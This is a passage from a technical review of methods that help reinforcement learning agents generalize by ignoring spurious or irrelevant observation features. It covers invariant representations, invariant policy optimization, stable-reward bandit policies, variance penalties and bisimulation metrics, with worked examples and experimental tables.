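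In the only experiment where an agent learned by trial and error, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a cart, and it observed a short list of variables instead of images. The list included a number identifying the environment and a spurious variable, which equaled one of the true state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test. The researchers added noise to the true variable but not to this scaled copy, which encouraged the agent to rely on the copy.

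Over 10 seeds, MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did when trained on the pooled data. MISA also beat a version of soft actor-critic with an invariant risk minimization penalty. Standard soft actor-critic failed at test even without the added noise. The result supports the method, but a generalization gap doesn't by itself show how well an agent performs at test.

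More recently, Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested an agent called CausalPPO on versions of CartPole with added spurious features. It removed 99.8% to 100% of the generalization gap. Because CausalPPO is built to ignore the spurious features, this result shows how much an agent can gain from dropping them, but not how it could identify them.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the values in the learned model can be from the true ones. Take the expected return from choosing some action and then following a suitably smooth policy. The learned model's figure for this return differs from the true one by at most

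$$\frac{E_R + \gamma L E_D}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Here $E_R$ is the largest error in predicted reward, $E_D$ is the largest error in predicted next features, and $L$ bounds how sharply values can change with the features.

They argue that this bound improves with the total number of samples from all training environments, whereas earlier bounds for learning across many tasks depended on the number of tasks. A few environments with plenty of data could therefore be enough. However, the errors in the new bound are worst cases over every possible observation, including those from environments the agent has never seen. For example, more images of a red kitchen and a blue one can lower the average error in those kitchens without limiting the largest error in a green one.

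The bound is also sensitive to single failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and perfect prediction of the next features, a maximum reward error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 1. If one unfamiliar background raises the maximum reward error to 0.5, the bound rises to 50. For comparison, no policy can have a discounted return above 100 in a task where the reward is at most 1 per step.

Another of their theorems deals with the change of environment directly. It bounds the model's average prediction error in a new environment by

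$$\delta + 2 L W_1,$$

where $\delta$ limits the prediction error in the training environment and $W_1$ measures how far the features in the new environment lie from those in training. In this bound, $L$ limits how quickly the dynamics can vary with the features. An invariant representation should make the distance small, so this describes well what the method is trying to achieve. But the dynamics of both environments must form one smooth function of the learned features, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements are hard to guarantee in practice. Low training error doesn't establish that the encoder will treat a new background correctly.

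### Hiding the environment can hide the state

A more specific objection concerns MISA's classifier. When it can no longer identify the environment, the features have the same distribution in every environment:

$$P(\phi(x) \mid e) \text{ is the same for every } e.$$

The theory behind the method requires something else, namely that the same features and action lead to the same results:

$$P(r, \phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a, e) \text{ is the same for every } e.$$

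Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a robot spends 80% of its time in the kitchen in environment 1 and 30% in environment 2. The room determines which actions are useful, and the rules in each room are the same in both environments, so a feature that records the room satisfies the second condition. But a classifier can use that feature to identify the environment 75% of the time, by predicting environment 1 when the robot is in the kitchen and environment 2 otherwise. The encoder can reduce the classifier to chance only by discarding information about the room. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, any rule that predicts the room from them must predict "kitchen" equally often in both, so it will be wrong at least 25% of the time on average.

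The classifier can also miss a spurious cue. In the door game, the lamp hangs over each door half the time in both training environments, so its position doesn't help identify the environment. How reliably the lamp predicts the prize does differ between the environments, but a classifier given only the lamp's position can't detect this. If the encoder has room for just one cue, the reward term will favour the lamp over the star because the lamp predicts the prize better in the pooled data, and the classifier won't prevent this.

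Research on domain adaptation, which trains a classifier on labelled data from one source and applies it to another, had already exposed the problem. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small counterexample. In the source data, $x$ lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when $x$ is above −1/2. In the target data, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when $x$ is below 3/2. The rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right for both. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match perfectly. But the upper half now has label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse, so any rule that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target.

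Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching the features forces errors whenever label frequencies differ between the two sets. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine matched features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" in that situation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ordinary training on the source data does better. For an agent, the hidden state plays the role of the label, and its frequency depends on the agent's behaviour. If the policy reacts to the background early in training, it will visit different states in different environments.

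Lyle acknowledges this difficulty and says it is why the pole experiment uses a list of variables instead of images. The camera-angle experiment avoided it because the expert chose its actions from the cheetah's internal state, so the camera didn't influence which states appeared in the data. Matching the features is much safer then.

Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, tested a remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach positions shown in images. They matched features using a statistical distance instead of a classifier, but this has the same problem when state visits differ between environments. They therefore replayed the same action sequences in every training environment. Since the dynamics were nearly deterministic, the arm passed through nearly the same hidden states each time, and they matched features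 only on this data. Another term pushed apart the features of different observations, to prevent the encoder from matching features by making them similar for every observation. The replayed sequences made up about 15% of the data.

When Han and colleagues removed the replayed data but kept the matching, the agent failed to learn well even in its training environments, because its features mixed up different states. This is direct evidence for the objection. The full method also did best on unseen backgrounds, as this table of final errors shows.

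| Task | Skew-Fit, the base algorithm | MISA | Matching on replayed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.076 |
| Open a door | 0.194 | 0.255 | 0.106 |
| Push a puck | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.069 |
| Pick up an object | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

MISA did worse than the base algorithm on all four tasks, even though it received the true distance to the goal as its reward and the base algorithm didn't. Han and colleagues suspect a cause other than the classifier. What counts as relevant can depend on the goal, so MISA may in effect have to learn a new representation for every goal. The table shows that MISA's early success didn't carry over to these tasks, but not why. The remedy needs nearly deterministic dynamics and a way to repeat the same actions from the same start, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult with a physical robot.

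Researchers continued to use environment classifiers. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent's encoder against one when environments share their dynamics but look different. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) uses one to learn from demonstrations, and adds terms that make the learner copy the expert's actions and stay close to the states the expert visited. The objection is weaker in that setting if the experts visit the same states equally often in every environment.

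### Later identifiability results

The linear algorithm is guaranteed to find the right variables under certain conditions, but MISA has no comparable guarantee for images. A later paper by Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, tries to provide one with a framework that covers invariant policies, representations and dynamics models. The framework guarantees identifiability, meaning that suitable data can determine the representation, and generalization to unseen environments. It beat a variety of baselines on synthetic and real-world data. The guarantees extend the theory to raw observations, but they still require assumptions about how environments change and a diverse set of training environments in which the spurious features vary.

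Lu's thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation*, also covers cases where an agent should keep some information specific to its environment. If friction differs between two environments, for example, the agent may need to know the friction to act well. The thesis describes a method that represents shared factors separately from those that change between environments, so that an agent can adapt its policy from a few samples without optimizing it again.

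*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang et al., 2024) drops the assumption that environments share the same underlying spaces. A new environment might introduce a type of object that was absent from training, along with state variables to describe it. The agent could not have learned whether those variables matter by comparing earlier environments, so it has to change its representation after entering the new one.

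## Can the policy itself be made invariant?

The methods of the previous section first learn which parts of an observation matter and then train a policy on those parts. Sonar and colleagues apply the invariance requirement directly to the policy. Their method, invariant policy optimization, doesn't need a model of the dynamics or the reward. It looks for features on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment. In the coloured-key task, the agent should fetch the key whether it is red or green, so the hope is that it will learn a rule that doesn't depend on colour.

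### A game with one policy per environment

The method tries to solve

$$\max_{\Phi, \pi} \sum_e G^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} G^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $\Phi$ turns an observation into features, $\pi$ chooses an action from those features, and $G^e$ is the expected return in environment $e$. This is invariant risk minimization with a policy in place of the predictor and return in place of error.

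This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. Sonar and colleagues therefore turn it into a game, an approach taken from earlier work on invariant risk minimization. Each environment $e$ has its own policy $\pi^e$, but the agent always acts on the average of these policies. If there are only a few possible actions, each policy gives every action a score, and the method averages the scores before converting them into probabilities. The payoff for $\pi^e$ is the return that the averaged policy earns in environment $e$.

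The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no policy can increase its payoff by changing alone. If each policy can move the average anywhere, the average at equilibrium must be the best possible in every environment, as the constraint requires. Under technical conditions on the policies, the game's equilibria without randomization between strategies correspond exactly to the invariant policies.

Training looks for an equilibrium by taking turns:

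1. Update the shared features $\Phi$ to increase total return, or leave them fixed.
2. Update the first environment's policy to improve the averaged policy's return there, while holding the other policies still.
3. Recompute the average, do the same for the next environment, and repeat.

The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Alternating the updates often works in practice, but it doesn't always reach an equilibrium.

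Sonar and colleagues often skip the update to $\Phi$ and give the policies the whole observation. They argue that if a policy can succeed using features without colour, a policy given the whole observation can also succeed by ignoring colour. The policies then have to learn which features to use.

### Three experiments

The first experiment was a linear control problem with a 20-dimensional state. The agent's cost grew with the size of the state and of its actions, so it had to keep both small. Its observation contained the full state in scrambled form, along with 1,000 distractor values that were also computed from the state, but by a different random formula in each environment. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the cost in a new environment over 10 seeds.

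| Method | 2 training environments | 10 training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled cost | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| Overparameterized policy | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| Invariant policy optimization, fixed features | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| Invariant policy optimization, learned features | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |
| Oracle that sees the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 |

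The overparameterized policy has an extra linear layer, which earlier work found makes learned policies depend less on distractors. Invariant policy optimization clearly beat it here, but not in every setting. With five environments and only 100 distractor values, the overparameterized policy had a lower cost (36.3) than the two versions of invariant policy optimization (42.5 and 38.5).

The second experiment used the coloured-key task on a 5 × 5 grid. Agents trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green, and earned more reward for reaching the goal sooner. Invariant policy optimization and ordinary PPO both averaged 0.94 on the training colours. On grey keys, invariant policy optimization averaged 0.85 ± 0.03 over 10 seeds and PPO averaged 0.80 ± 0.12. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The smaller spread for invariant policy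 optimization suggests that it may mainly prevent occasional bad runs.

In the third, a simulated robot had to open doors with a hook. It trained with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 and was then tested on much stiffer hinges. The table gives the percentage of doors opened, over five seeds.

| Friction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96.6 ± 2.1 | 94.0 ± 3.6 | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 83.4 ± 12.0 | 78.2 ± 13.7 |
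| Invariant policy optimization | 99.0 ± 1.3 | 96.0 ± 2.7 | 93.8 ± 5.9 | 87.4 ± 9.8 | 81.0 ± 12.6 |

Invariant policy optimization did better than PPO at every setting, but the spreads overlap. At friction 1.5, the difference is about a third of a standard error. The robots' behaviour is more suggestive. With invariant policy optimization, the robot hooked the handle in all five runs. With PPO, it pushed with the outside of the hook in three runs, hooked the handle in one and mixed the two in another. Pushing works on a loose door but is less reliable on a stiff one.

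### Did the constraint produce these gains?

Caution is warranted because all three tasks are small and the invariance constraint doesn't rule out the distractors in the first two.

In the coloured keys example, red keys appear only in one training environment and green keys only in the other. A policy could have separate rules for red and green keys and be optimal in both environments. The constraint doesn't determine what the policy should do with a grey key. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) makes the general point for prediction that every predictor is invariant if environments differ only in which inputs they contain and each input has the same relation to the target everywhere. In that case, requiring invariance shouldn't improve on ordinary training.

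The same is true of the linear control problem. A policy that uses only the state is optimal in every environment, so any policy that minimizes the pooled cost must be optimal in each training environment. Many of these policies use the distractors. This is possible when the distractor weights have the same combined effect in every training environment, because the weights on the state can then compensate for it. For each component of the action, ten environments place only 180 conditions on 1,000 distractor weights, so many choices of weights remain. It would take 51 environments to force all the distractor weights to zero.

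With fixed features, the game is also very close to pooled training in this problem. If the linear policies take small, plain gradient steps, their average moves in the same direction as a single policy trained on the pooled cost. The large difference in the results must come from details of training, such as the starting weights, the order of updates or the Adam optimizer, which rescales each policy's steps separately. Invariant policy optimization also used half the learning rate of ordinary training in all three experiments. Comparing it with an average of several ordinary policies trained at the same rate would help show whether the game itself matters.

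### A stable best action can still be the wrong one

In the door game from the first section, the constraint does have something to rule out. The following argument follows from that game's success rates and is not an experimental result.

The lamp alone satisfies the constraint, because following it is the best policy in both training environments. The star alone also satisfies it. The objective then selects the lamp, because its total success across the two environments is 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70, compared with 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 for the star. But the lamp usually fails in environment 3.

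If the features reveal both cues and the lamp's position depends only on where the prize is, the agent should follow the lamp in environment 1 but the star in environment 2 when the cues disagree. No single policy is optimal in both, so the constraint rejects these features. But the learner can still discard the star, because features that hide the star and keep the lamp satisfy the constraint. No other rule has a higher total than 1.70.

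Fixing the features so that the policies always see both cues creates a different problem. When the cues disagree, the first policy's payoff rises as the average score shifts towards the lamp, and the second's rises as it shifts towards the star. If the scores have no limit, each policy can always gain by raising its score for its own cue, so the game has no equilibrium. If the scores have equal limits, they cancel out and the agent picks a door at random whenever the cues disagree. It then succeeds 87.5% of the time in environment 1, 77.5% in environment 2 and 45% in environment 3. The 45% is better than following the lamp would achieve in environment 3, but far below the 80% from following the star. As Sonar and colleagues say in their argument for fixed features, a policy that ignores the lamp exists, but it isn't an equilibrium of this game.

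Requiring a stable best action is therefore weaker than requiring a stable expected reward. Any change in the lamp's reliability changes the expected reward from following it, but the best action changes only if the lamp becomes wrong more often than right. To reject the lamp by comparing best actions, the designer would need a training environment where following it is a mistake.

### What stable rewards guarantee

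Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) use the stronger requirement in *Invariant Policy Learning* and prove what it guarantees. They study contextual bandits, decision problems that end after one action, like the door game. The agent sees some variables while others stay hidden, and the reward depends on both kinds and on the action. How these variables arise can differ between environments, but the reward rule stays the same. A set of visible variables is invariant if, whenever the policy uses only that set, the reward has the same distribution given those variables in every environment. By this definition, the star is invariant but the lamp is not.

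They also show that training on pooled data is enough when the agent can see everything relevant to the reward and every environment can produce the same observations. Invariance matters when a visible variable stands in for a hidden one, as the lamp does when the agent can't see the prize.

One of their examples has two visible variables, $X^1$ and $X^2$, and a hidden one, $U$. Action 0 adds $U$ to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. The agent can use $X^1$ to estimate $U$, because

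$$X^1 = \gamma_e U + \text{noise},$$

but $\gamma_e$ is 1 in training and −1 at test. Suppose $U$ and the noise both have a standard normal distribution, and the agent observes $X^1 = 2$. In training, $U$ is then 1 on average, so the hidden variable makes action 0 better by 2 points. At test $U$ is −1 on average, and the same choice is worse by 2 points. A policy based only on $X^2$ avoids the reversal.

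Their main theorem concerns the best policy among those that use an invariant set. In every environment, including unseen ones, this policy earns at least as much on average as always taking the same action. Under further assumptions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of any policy. The most important assumption is that every environment has a counterpart with the same distribution of observations, in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones. Without such environments, ignoring an unstable variable can be a mistake. If the lamp's accuracy varied only between 85% and 95%, for example, the agent would do better to follow it.

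Finding an invariant set from past data requires care because the data depend on the policy that collected them. If that policy used $X^1$, the reward can appear unstable given $X^2$ even though a policy can safely rely on $X^2$. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the data to resemble data collected by a policy that uses only the variables being tested. Their algorithm tests every subset this way, trains a policy on each subset that passes, and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward.

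They tried the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. The researchers grouped 21 research sites into four environments, roughly corresponding to continents. They trained policies to choose a low, medium or high dose, testing on each environment after training on the other three. On the original data, the invariant policies did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial variable whose relation to those factors differed between environments. With these changes, the invariant policies did better than ordinary ones in most test environments. In one, the method failed to discard the artificial variable, possibly because the three training environments were too similar.

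### Keeping only the effect of the action stable

Requiring the whole reward distribution to stay the same across environments can be too strict. A stiff door takes longer to open, so the expected return falls even if hooking the handle is still the best approach. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker condition, which requires only the difference in expected reward between actions to stay the same. In one of its examples, each environment adds its own fixed amount to the reward whatever the agent does, but taking the action always adds $1 + X$ on average. The expected total reward given $X$ therefore varies across environments, but the agent can choose well using only the effect of the action, which stays the same.

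In the door game, the lamp still fails this condition. Choosing the lamp's door instead of the other raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points in environment 1 and by 50 in environment 2. For the star, the increase is 60 points in both. Saengkyongam and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, argmax-invariance, which requires only the same best action in every environment. They liken it to Sonar and colleagues' principle and note that it isn't sufficient for their own guarantees, which agrees with the derivation above.

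They tested the idea on data from HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests walks to its users. They treated each of 27 users as an environment and based the reward on the number of steps in the next half hour. No set of variables passed the test for a fully stable reward, but five sets passed the test for a stable effect. Every set that included how much the user engaged with the app failed. Policies built on the stable sets beat a policy using all the variables for 17 of the 27 users (p = 0.008), though the average improvement was slight. The study had ended, so the researchers couldn't try the policies on real people and instead evaluated them using a model fitted to each user's data.

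Both papers deal with single decisions, and the HeartSteps analysis leaves out most dependence over time. The 2021 paper describes the extension to problems with long-term consequences as future work.

### Penalties on unequal performance

Testing subsets isn't practical for a large neural network, but a penalty during training can encourage similar stability. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes to minimize

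$$\sum_e L^e + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(L^1, \dots, L^m),$$

where $L^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $m$ is the number of training environments, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A learner that relies on an unstable cue will usually do better in some environments than in others, and the second term penalizes the difference.

With the variance penalty, the learner can reject the lamp even when it outputs only an action. The lamp's failure rates are 5% and 25%, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.01. The star's are 20% and 20%, which add up to 0.40 with no variance. Of these two rules, the star has the lower penalized total when $\beta$ is above 10. The learner then succeeds less often in environment 1 but uses a cue that works equally well in both.

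The paper tests the variance penalty on simulated control tasks with the same kind of spurious variable as the pole experiment in the previous section. The agent used soft actor-critic and learned to predict its next three rewards. The variance penalty beat both pooled training and an invariant risk minimization penalty over 10 runs on each of two tasks, making a figure walk and spinning an object with a finger. The researchers had tuned the settings on a third task, which makes the comparison fairer.

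The penalty has a serious weakness when some environments are harder than others. Suppose the best policy succeeds 90% of the time in an easy environment and 60% in a hard one, where chance plays a larger part. A strong penalty will then favour a policy that does worse than it could in the easy environment. In linear prediction tests where the unavoidable noise in the target varied between environments, the penalty did poorly and invariant risk minimization did much better. An analysis of a simple case shows that the penalty can even select a variable that the target causes and discard the target's own cause.

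The timing of the penalty also matters. In the coloured-digit task from the first section, it worked best when the researchers strengthened it after the network had learned useful features but before it began memorizing examples. Once a network has memorized its training data, its loss is close to zero in every environment, so the penalty has almost no effect. The same happens with the invariant risk minimization penalty.

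A penalty can also apply to the agent's critic, which estimates future return. Because a critic outputs estimates instead of actions, requiring one critic to be the best in every environment would reveal reliance on the lamp. But a critic's estimates also depend on the dynamics and the agent's later actions, so a penalty could discard a useful feature, such as the position of a door handle, just because doors take longer to open in one environment.

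*Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns transformations of states and actions that should leave the value unchanged, then penalizes both the critic and the policy for failing to respect them. It doesn't compare labelled environments, so it doesn't directly test Sonar and colleagues' idea. In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to learning a representation. They use a learned causal graph to stand in for hidden variables that affect both the agent's state and its goal, and report significantly better generalization than existing methods on several benchmarks. Like the 2021 bandit theory, their work addresses hidden variables that make unreliable features look useful.

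## How can an agent learn to ignore what does not affect its task?

The methods so far learn what to ignore by comparing environments. An agent often has only one environment, full of irrelevant details such as clouds and passing people. The agent can still learn from its own experience which details affect neither present nor later reward. A bisimulation relation ignores such details, but it treats two states as completely different even if their rewards differ by only 0.001. A bisimulation metric measures how much they differ.

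### A distance between states

The metric adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between what can happen next:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big( |R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Because $d$ itself gives the distance between states, the definition is recursive. It has exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1.

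In a simple example, a robot is one step from a charger and the discount factor is 0.9. Its only action is to drive forward, which gives no reward at this step. On a dry floor it always reaches the charger. On a wet floor it reaches the charger half the time and otherwise gets stuck. At the next step, it receives a reward of 1 if it is at the charger or 0 if it is stuck, and the episode ends. The distance between the charger state and the stuck state is therefore 1.

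| Pair of states | Reward difference now | Distance between next states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor with a red wall, dry floor with a blue wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry floor with a red wall, wet floor with a red wall | 0 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

The wall colour makes no difference, even though it may fill most of the image. The water matters, although it doesn't affect the current reward. The second distance also equals the difference in expected return, since the expected return is 0.9 on the dry floor and 0.45 on the wet one. In general, the difference in expected return is never larger than the distance.

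The maximum over actions is hard to compute when there are many actions, and it counts differences that arise only from actions a sensible agent would never take. Most practical methods use an on-policy version, which averages rewards and next states over the current policy's actions.

### Training an encoder to match the distances

Deep Bisimulation for Control, introduced by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trains a neural network so that distances between its features match bisimulation distances. It pairs up past observations at random and minimizes

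$$J(\phi) = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2,$$

where $z = \phi(x)$ are the features of observation $x$ and $r$ is the observed reward. The learned model $\hat P$ predicts the next features as a normal distribution, because the distance $W_2$ between two normal distributions has a simple formula. The bar means that this loss does not adjust the features inside the prediction. Training alternates between the policy, the encoder and the model, and the agent's estimates of return also shape the encoder.

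Earlier methods often trained the features to reconstruct the image, so the features had to encode the clouds as accurately as the road. Deep Bisimulation for Control does not train features this way. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested it on a highway-driving task and on simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them, and found it substantially more robust to distractions than methods based on reconstructing or contrasting images.

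### When everything looks the same

The method learns its distances from rewards, so it gets little training signal when rewards are rare. Before the robot first reaches the charger, every reward it has seen is 0. If the encoder gives every observation the same features, the predicted next features are also the same, and the loss is zero. The encoder then represents the wet floor and the dry floor identically before the robot can learn why they differ.

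Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse this collapse and the opposite problem, in which the features grow without limit. To limit this growth, they cap the length of the feature vectors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true distance can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so a maximum length of 50 is enough. To prevent collapse, they reward the agent for reaching states its model predicts badly, and train the features to predict which action the agent took. Neither signal depends on the task's reward. The resulting agent solved control tasks with distractions that earlier methods failed to solve.

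*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) instead compares predicted rewards and proves that the distances cannot all collapse to zero, assuming the reward model's errors vary. But random errors could also separate states that ought to be together.

### Noise that runs by itself

To say exactly what an agent should ignore, researchers often use the exogenous block MDP, from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). It adds a further split to the block MDP: the hidden state consists of a task state $s$ and noise $\xi$, with

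$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(\xi' \mid \xi), \qquad \text{reward} = R(s, a).$$

The noise changes by itself, whatever the agent does, and has no effect on the task state or the reward. A video playing behind a robot is one example.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the original metric gives distance 0 to any two observations that differ only in such noise. The on-policy metric is guaranteed to do the same only if the policy also ignores the noise, and even an optimal policy may not ignore it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 10/9 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both actions have a value of 1, so an optimal policy could take the first under a cloudy sky and the second under a clear one. The on-policy distance between the two skies is then 1 + 0.9 × 10/9 = 2, although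 the sky is irrelevant to the task.

A bisimulation metric doesn't solve the separate problem of spurious cues. In the first environment of the door game, moving only the lamp changes the chance that a given door hides the prize by 81 percentage points, while moving only the star changes it by 16. A metric learned there would give the lamp about five times as much weight as the star.

### Keeping what the agent can control

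An agent can also look for features that its actions affect, without using rewards. An inverse dynamics model receives two observations and predicts the action the agent took after the first. The model can infer which way a robot moved from its position before and after the move, without using the clouds, so the features can leave the clouds out.

Features learned from two observations one step apart may miss things that matter later. For example, a wall ten steps away has no effect on the robot's next move. Multistep models compare observations further apart, but according to *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), common versions need the designer to choose the number of steps, and a poor choice can lose information needed for control. The paper's method instead builds up the information recursively, much as a bisimulation metric does, but with actions in place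 of rewards.

This approach can lose information that the task needs. Suppose a car earns 1 for driving on at a green light, −10 for driving on at a red one, and 0 for waiting. The car can't change the light, and two images of the car's position are enough to show whether it moved, so an inverse model can discard the light's colour. The original bisimulation metric puts the red and green situations at least 11 apart, because their rewards for driving on differ by 11.

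| Feature | Can the car affect it? | Does reward depend on it? | Original bisimulation metric | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | No | No | Ignores | Ignores |
| Car's position | Yes | Yes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Traffic light | No | Yes | Keeps | May ignore |
| Radio volume | Yes | No | Ignores | Keeps |

The on-policy metric can also wrongly treat red and green lights as equivalent. If the car's current policy is always to wait, it receives a reward of 0 at every light, so the distance between red and green is 0.

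Inverse models also depend on how the agent gathered its data. If a robot tends to turn left when a cloud passes, and the images leave some doubt about which action it took, the cloud helps predict that action, so the features may include the cloud. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) points out that the usual guarantees assume a data-gathering policy that already ignores whatever the agent can't control.

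Bastankhah and colleagues train the agent for empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. The agent practises many skills, and a network predicts which skill it used from the starting state and a later one. They prove that this objective has solutions in which neither the skills nor the features depend on what is irrelevant to control. The objective yields separate features for what the agent can do next and for how it reached a state. A locked door and an open one may be equally easy to reach but offer very different futures, so only the features for what the agent can do next need to distinguish them.

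The features gave substantially higher reward on later tasks under severe noise. Because they were learned without reward, they may also suit several tasks, whereas bisimulation features can lack information that a new task requires. The proofs assume an ideal network that keeps only the information needed to identify skills. Even with such a network, the traffic light remains a problem, because its colour doesn't change where the car can physically go.

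### A test across 370 configurations

Most papers on bisimulation metrics reported only the agent's return and combined the metric with several other training signals, so it was unclear whether the metric caused the improvement. Luo and colleagues compared five methods based on such metrics with two baselines that don't use them. The baselines were soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which extends soft actor-critic by also predicting the reward and the agent's own next features (self-prediction).

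The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite. In 20 of them the agent received a list of state variables with random numbers added as distractors, and in 14 it received images. The 370 configurations break down as follows:

- 200 combined the 20 state-variable tasks with 10 settings for the amount of noise.
- 84 combined the 14 image tasks with six backgrounds: plain, still images and videos in grey or colour, and random noise.
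- 30 used six of the state-variable tasks and scrambled the noise together with the true variables.
- 56 tested the image agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

Deep Bisimulation for Control consistently did worst, and both baselines were competitive. SimSR, which measures distance by the angle between feature vectors, did best on most state-variable tasks, and another metric method, RAP, did best on most image tasks. However, Luo and colleagues kept RAP's published settings, which give part of its distance formula a weight of one millionth. They say this almost disables the metric learning.

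They then selected six state-variable tasks and added layer normalization, which rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread. This table shows the average returns over the six tasks in the noisiest setting.

| Method | Uses a metric? | Uses self-prediction? | Original return | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
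| Deep Bisimulation for Control | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| The same with capped features | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP more than doubled its return and matched SimSR without using a metric. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already normalizes its features in another way. SimSR's performance fell sharply without self-prediction. Self-prediction plausibly helps here because the added noise is unpredictable, so storing it in the features makes the next features harder to predict.

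High return doesn't prove that an encoder ignores noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. They took an observation, changed only its noise, and recorded how far the features moved. They compared this distance, $\text{Pos}$, with the average distance between randomly chosen observations, $\text{Neg}$:

$$\text{denoising factor} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}.$$

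If changing the noise moves the features by 2 on average and the features of two random observations are 6 apart on average, the factor is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The factor is 1 if the noise doesn't affect the features at all, and 0 if changing the noise moves them as far as the average distance between random observations. An encoder can have a factor of 1 and still leave out information the task needs, as it would in the driving example if its features recorded the car's position but not the traffic light.

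The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparisons between agents with different policies can be misleading. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a test in which a soft actor-critic agent gathered the data and a separate encoder learned from that data without affecting the agent. Encoders trained only to match a metric filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. These results are the study's strongest evidence that the metrics themselves contributed little.

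The results also cast doubt on how earlier papers had tested these methods. Grey videos, the usual distraction, were not much harder for the baselines than a plain background. Soft actor-critic's return fell only slightly on new videos, which leaves little for a metric to improve. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting. Every method struggled with unseen still images, which vary less during training than videos do.

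The study covers simulated movement tasks and a single underlying learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues mostly kept each method's published settings, which researchers had tuned for images, so the metric methods might do better on state variables with more tuning. To isolate the metric, they left out the exploration reward and action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to prevent collapse, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit from the full method.

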